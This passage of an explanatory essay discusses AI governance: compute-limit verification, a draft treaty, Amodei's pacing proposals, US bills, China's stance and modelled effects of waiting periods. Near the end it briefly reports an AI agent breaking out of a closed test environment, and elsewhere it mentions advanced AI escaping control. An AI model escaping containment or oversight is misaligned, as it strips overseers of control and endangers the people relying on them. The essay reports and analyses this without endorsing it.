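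Reinforcement learning makes the inspectors' job harder. Much of the work is having the model produce answers and scoring them, which looks a lot like serving customers. A company could also spread that work over several sites more easily than pretraining, which needs very fast connections between chips.

One response is to make the limits much stricter. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. These rules would address algorithmic progress, but inspectors would have to look for groups of chips that fit in a small room and police what scientists work on.

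In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check how a company trains its models as well as test the finished ones. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily.

Embedded evaluators could catch most of the tricks that would fool a test. But they would be much harder to arrange between rival countries, because Coe and Vaynman's problem would be severe. A Chinese inspector with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn how it trains frontier models so cheaply, and China could then do the same. Anthropic would not even let METR publish most of its best evidence. Shavit's method reveals less, because inspectors repeat only small parts of the training and the two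 sides could keep the data on a computer that neither controls alone.

American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union burn a missile, but a company cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of an AI model. An agreement could therefore restrain the next generation of models much more easily than it could eliminate the current one.

For now, inspectors could probably detect very large training runs often enough to support an agreement. Their detection rate would fall each year as training required less computing power, and might eventually become too low to support one.

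### Who would join

Many people who build frontier AI say they want a way to slow it down. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown, so someone who opposed slowing down now could still sign.

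Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, said that this "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that an extra year or two would allow much better work on alignment. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, but the companies that agreed also stand to gain, because rules that bind everyone would protect the leaders from being overtaken.

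*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies in the United States. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also bar a company from using a much stronger new model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

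Some critics think this is far too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of the plan, but argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States needs a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research at once to show it was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China were determined to race.

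Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to use its lead to work on safety without China's help. If alignment takes ten years, American law alone cannot provide enough time.

Congress could impose limits on American companies but has not yet done so. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December, compares three major proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, comes closest to restraining capabilities because it would let the government limit how fast they grow. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to take effect. At the current rate measured by METR, time horizons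 would become 32 times as long in that period.

*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. That may change the bills' prospects. The government can also act without a new law. In June 2026, by Parekh's account, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days. This kept customers from using the models but didn't stop Anthropic from developing better ones.

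China's position is less clear. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and in September 2026 China and the United States took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither the organisation nor the hotline would limit what AI can do. Parekh summed up the first reaction to Amodei's September essay as "Washington and Beijing pass."

An equal limit might suit China better than the United States, because the country in the lead would reach it first and the other could catch up. The naval treaty of 1922 instead gave Japan a lower limit than the United States, which Japan's navy came to resent. But Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping American controls on chip exports, so Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted a limit to stay ahead. They might still accept a limit if they thought advanced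 AI could escape their own control.

Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. A year is short for a treaty. START took nine years to negotiate, while campaigners against mines got a treaty in 14 months by leaving out the countries that objected. An AI agreement that left out the United States or China would defeat its purpose, since they build nearly all frontier models.

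UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on much longer, but they concern limits on how AI is used rather than on its capabilities. Members of the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus, have discussed the subject since 2014. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. A treaty might require a person to approve each attack, but an army could obey that rule and still buy the most capable model available. China likewise said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which also limits only how AI is used.

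Sceptics expect any limit on capability to fail because somebody will cheat. Scharre and Lamberth describe the argument that AI is exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology developed mostly by civilians. They agree that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but think narrower agreements could work. The sceptics' best precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose true size stayed hidden for nearly two decades.

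The Soviet Union faced no inspections, however, and building a frontier model still takes far more equipment than growing anthrax. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if a few hundred chips were enough to build one. It is also stronger against a permanent ban than against a slowdown of a few years, because a slowdown would give a cheat less time to build secret data centres.

What would happen to a country that cheated? Constantin writes that Altman and Brockman's proposal does not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules, or who would find out. Fujimoto and Benz mention one idea for states, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate AI. Sabotage would be a stronger answer to Iklé than sanctions, but it could start a war, especially if a government acted on mistaken intelligence.

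### Slowing down alone

Without waiting for an agreement, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each frontier-advancing model to research stronger ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

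Forecasters have used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what such steps would achieve. The estimates below come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe them the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

| Step | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
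|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can improve their methods during the six weeks and then train a better model than they would have in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of the delay's effect is slightly too low. The waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model, but researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

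All these figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has seen, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. But they would have to be far off to change the conclusion, because Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, and even a 60-day legal wait would yield about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

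Anthropic does not seem to have given up much. Parekh reports that its share price rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company. When an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, both training and testing, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and it has since resumed training.

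These steps might matter more if other companies matched them. The matching pledges of 1991 were easier because both governments were glad to be rid of most of the weapons they withdrew. AI companies, by contrast, very much want their next models. But a 14-day wait is simple enough for them to copy without negotiating, and embedded evaluators could confirm that they kept to it. If OpenAI and Google adopted the same wait, Anthropic could extend its own to 30 or 60 days with less fear of falling behind.
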